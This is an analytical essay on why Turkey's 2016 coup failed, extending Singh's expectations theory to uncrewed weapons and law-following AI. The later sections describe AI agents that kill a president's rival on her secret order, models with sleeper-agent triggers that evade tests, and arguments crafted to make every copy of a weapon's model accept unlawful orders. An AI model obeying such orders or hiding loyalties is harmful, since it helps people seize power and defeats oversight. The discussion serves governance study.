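| 12.15 a.m. | A newsreader on the state broadcaster, TRT, reads out the plotters' statement |
| 12.25 a.m. | Erdoğan calls people onto the streets in a video call to CNN Türk |
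| 2 a.m. | A loyal sergeant shoots the rebel general who has come to take over the Special Forces headquarters |
| 2.40 a.m. | A rebel jet bombs parliament |
| 3.20 a.m. | Erdoğan lands in Istanbul |
| 6.40 a.m. | Soldiers on one of the bridges surrender |
| Noon | The last rebels, at the General Staff headquarters, are negotiating their surrender |

The government blames the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who lived in the United States and had once been Erdoğan's ally. Until his death in 2024, Gülen denied ordering the coup. Esen and Gumuscu describe a wide consensus that his followers were behind it, though this does not establish who gave the orders.

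### Why the attempt failed

Early discovery forced the plotters to hurry. They had planned to start at 3 a.m., when most people would have been asleep, but moved the start to 8 p.m. because they feared exposure, according to *July 15 Revisited* by SETA, a think tank close to the government. SETA says the change caused panic and kept orders from being passed on properly. The pilot who gave the warning testified that his superiors wanted him to help abduct the head of intelligence by helicopter.

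Erdoğan said he first heard of the coup from his brother-in-law, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why Akar and the intelligence chief did not warn him sooner. Some critics conclude that the government knew of the plot and let it go ahead, or even staged it. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that a coup can be real and still give a leader a pretext for taking more power. It adds that a statistical forecast had ranked Turkey eleventh in the world for the risk of a failed coup in 2016.

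In *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (2016), Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, blamed bad tactics. He says plotters must first seize or kill the head of government, and must immobilise any forces outside the plot. Commandos attacked Erdoğan's hotel on the coast, but he had already left. The government still had working jets, which later bombed the runways at Akıncı, the rebels' main air base. The police also fought back, and 62 of them died, according to the Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Facts on the July 15th Coup Attempt*.

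The plotters also failed to win over the top of the army. Akar testified that he refused to support them even at gunpoint. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the army in Istanbul, stayed loyal and announced that the rebels were acting outside the chain of command, as Bianet reported. The commander of the Special Forces ordered the shooting of the rebel general. These refusals probably hurt the coup more than any by ordinary soldiers, because each one also showed other officers that the army had not changed sides.

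The evidence about the lower ranks is mixed. Many conscripts and cadets said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. But defendants facing life in prison had a good reason to say they had been misled, and courts convicted many of them anyway. Some tank crews stopped when crowds surrounded them and handed over their vehicles. Other crews fired on people in the streets from tanks and helicopters (Kurt, 2016). The embassy counts 174 civilians among the dead.

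Rebel F-16 pilots reportedly had Erdoğan's plane in their sights but did not fire. They may have refused, but they could also have been short of fuel or have mistaken the plane for an airliner, since it was using an airline's call sign.

Phones and the internet stayed on for most of the night. Soldiers attacked the satellite operator Türksat and killed two of its employees, but private television channels kept broadcasting. Mobile phones carried Erdoğan's video call and a text message asking people to resist, and mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers. The plotters could not easily have cut the mobile network because some of them were coordinating the coup in a WhatsApp group.

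Esen and Gumuscu argue that the ruling party could bring out crowds because it had extensive resources and already controlled much of the media. Gareth Jenkins, a specialist on Turkey, thought the plotters had planned quite well but were using "a playbook from the 1970s" (quoted in ISDP, *Gareth Jenkins in iNews on the Reasons Why the Turkey Coup Failed*, 2016).

Henri Barkey, a scholar of Turkey, may have gone too far when he told Young (2017), in *Coup and Countercoup in Turkey*, that the coup was "doomed to fail". DW's *Coup failure* reports that about half of all military coups succeed, and warns against concluding from this one's failure that it was half-hearted. If the plotters had started at 3 a.m. and caught the president in bed, he might never have made his video call. The pilot's warning looks like the most important single cause of the failure, but it was decisive only because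 so many people could then resist.

### Coups as contests over expectations

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) offers a way to fit these causes together. Singh studied every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had fought on either side. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, contrasts Singh's theory with two older ones: Luttwak's view that a coup is a battle won by the better tacticians, and the view that it is an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their politics had mattered little and that they had joined whichever side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers.

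Suppose an officer gains *b* if he joins plotters who win, loses *c* if he joins plotters who fail, and neither gains nor loses if he stays out. If he thinks they will win with probability *p*, he does better by joining only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If he would lose four times as much from a treason trial as he would gain from a promotion, he has to be more than 80 percent sure the plotters will win. If he also expects the winners to punish officers who stayed out, he will join at a lower probability.

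Each officer's estimate depends on what he thinks the others will do. That is why plotters want a radio or television station. Everyone who hears a broadcast knows that the others heard it too, whereas a thousand private calls might reach as many officers without any of them knowing what the others had heard. Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh calls the plotters' claim to have the army behind them "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Senior generals do this best because other officers believe them.

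Orbach thinks Turkey counts against part of Singh's theory, because the plotters seized a station and broadcast from it, as Singh would recommend, and still lost. In the interview *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), Singh took the failure as support for his theory, because the plotters never made themselves look like winners. The broadcast favours Singh's reading, because TRT's newsreader read the statement under duress, in the name of an unknown "Peace at Home Council", and no general appeared on screen to say that the army was behind the coup.

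But Orbach is probably right that one station is no longer enough, and that crowds matter more than Singh allowed. He also disputes Singh's claim that ideology is unimportant. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whose word they treated as final, ordered the army to suppress them.

### When some of the force has no beliefs

Singh's theory concerns people, who may change sides depending on who they expect to win. An uncrewed tank makes no such choice, so nobody can persuade it to change sides. Anyone who can send commands that its control system accepts can control it.

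This would help plotters keep the forces they have. The rebels of 2016 lost soldiers during the night as the coup began to look hopeless, but machines would go on obeying. Officers who knew this might take even a small force of machines seriously, because they could not expect it to shrink by morning. But the government might cut off all the machines at once, whereas a crewed force usually breaks up unit by unit. If every drone over the capital stopped responding in the same minute, every officer watching would lower his estimate of the plotters' chances at the same time.

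Machines on the government's side would be a serious obstacle to a coup. Davidson thought a tenth of an army could win by bluffing, but a bluff would not work on a drone under government control. The plotters would have to capture it, block it, or deceive the person who commands it. The more of an army consists of machines, the more a coup resembles Luttwak's battle. Singh's contest over expectations would continue among the people who hold the codes, fuel the aircraft and run the network, but there would be fewer of them, so each person's decision would matter more.

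### Thought experiment: the same night with uncrewed weapons

Suppose the plotters had uncrewed versions of the same aircraft and vehicles, and everything else about Turkey in 2016 stayed the same. The crew sizes below are rough assumptions, and the three ships are left out.

| Machines | Number | Crew of each | People replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 74 | 4 | 296 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 172 | 2 | 344 |
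| Helicopters | 37 | 3 | 111 |
| Fighter jets | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Other planes | 11 | 4 | 44 |
| Total | 318 | | 819 |

If one operator could supervise six machines, as the US Air Force plans for the Reaper, 53 people could do the work of 819. The plotters would need 766 fewer people, or about 9 percent of their force. Most of the others were on foot, arresting commanders, holding buildings and guarding hostages. Replacing them too would require the capable robot soldiers that Forethought imagines.

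The 766 people would still be worth replacing, because they include everyone who could refuse to fire a tank's gun or drop a bomb. The plotters would also have fewer people to deceive. With an uncrewed helicopter, they would not have needed the pilot who informed on them, and might have started at 3 a.m. as planned. Somebody else might still have talked, such as a technician who wondered why the helicopter was going out.

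Uncrewed tanks might also have fired on the crowds that stopped some of the crews. But an uncrewed tank has nobody inside to climb out and remove a blanket from its cameras or move a lorry blocking its path. A massacre by machines could also have turned undecided officers against the plotters.

The new weaknesses might have mattered most in the early evening. Akar banned military flights hours before the coup became public, but the rebel crews ignored the ban. If he or a loyal officer had been able to change the drones' codes, they could have kept the drones on the ground. The plotters might have prevented this by capturing the right people at headquarters first, so whether the codes helped or hurt the plotters would depend on where the army kept the codes.

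Akıncı air base would also have been a weak point if the plotters had relied on drones. The drones would have needed its runways, which loyal jets bombed, and its control stations, power supply and antennas. The plotters would also have needed the satellite operator to keep their links open, and SpaceX's actions in Ukraine show how quickly an operator can cut them.

Baykar builds Turkey's best-known armed drone, the TB2. Its chief technology officer in 2016 was Selçuk Bayraktar, who had married Erdoğan's daughter two months before the coup. Rebels flying the company's drones would have had to hope that Baykar had no way to disable them.

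Machines would have helped these plotters keep the plot secret and use violence, but would have made them more vulnerable to being cut off. Machines would also have done little about the plotters' main failure, which was that the president and most senior commanders remained free to tell the army that the coup was failing.

### Weapons that refuse orders

If crews disappear, software might take over their role of refusing unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should require AI agents that do government work to refuse to break the law for the people in charge of them, whom they would otherwise serve. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get their masters into trouble.

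A soldier who follows an illegal order risks prison and may also object to the order, but the threat of legal punishment does not deter an AI agent. In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her election rival. The agents take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human team would have had a legal duty to refuse, and any member could have exposed her.

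O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agencies test an AI agent before giving it government power, and deploy it only if it scores well enough. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the tests should check whether an agent obeys the law even when its instructions tell it not to. Punishing violations afterwards would not be enough, because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits, and after a successful coup there might be no independent court left.

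Forethought recommends similar rules for autonomous weapons, and tentatively suggests a stricter rule that the weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down a rebellion. Lower-ranking officers might each control a small group of weapons, or several people might have to approve any order to a large group of weapons, with a court able to veto it.

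The stricter rule, that a weapon never fires on citizens, would have been much easier to apply in Turkey than a general duty to follow the law. The plotters' statement claimed that they were restoring the constitution, and they held the head of the military captive and could have issued orders in his name. A weapon that had to determine which side was lawful could have received properly coded messages from both. Under the stricter rule, it would not have had to determine this. It would not have fired on the rebels either, but the government could still have used its police and crewed jets.

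Software that can refuse orders also lacks the independence of separate crews. Thousands of soldiers made their own decisions that night, and some changed their minds when they saw the crowds or heard the president. If every tank runs the same model, an argument that gets one tank to treat an unlawful order as lawful will probably work on all of them. Forethought expects plotters to use AI to write such arguments. An enemy could use the same weakness to make an army's weapons refuse lawful orders.

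### Who controls the refusal

The main objection to law-following AI is that whoever controls the model also controls what it refuses. An engineer with access to a model can change what it refuses by retraining it, while a commander has no such control over a soldier's conscience. The tests that O'Keefe and colleagues propose might miss a model that behaves well until it recognises a signal, as Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents did. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also examines technical limits on building legal compliance into AI.

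Forethought proposes dividing control. Separate teams would handle different stages of a model's training, and outsiders would audit it for hidden loyalties. Several people would keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them. Before loading the model into a weapon, a technician could check that its fingerprint still matched the copies they kept.

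This would make it difficult for a rebel officer to swap models unnoticed in a single night. It offers less protection against a head of state, who has years to appoint the auditors and approve a new model with a valid fingerprint. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that he would need help to remove some and that other powerful people could resist. The fingerprint would show only that nobody had changed the model since the audit, so any loyalty the auditors had missed would remain.

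A leader who can change the law may not need to change the AI model. Four days after the coup failed, Turkey's government declared a state of emergency, which let it dismiss more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including judges, police officers and soldiers. Many denied any part in the plot. An AI system that followed the law at the time might have processed every dismissal.
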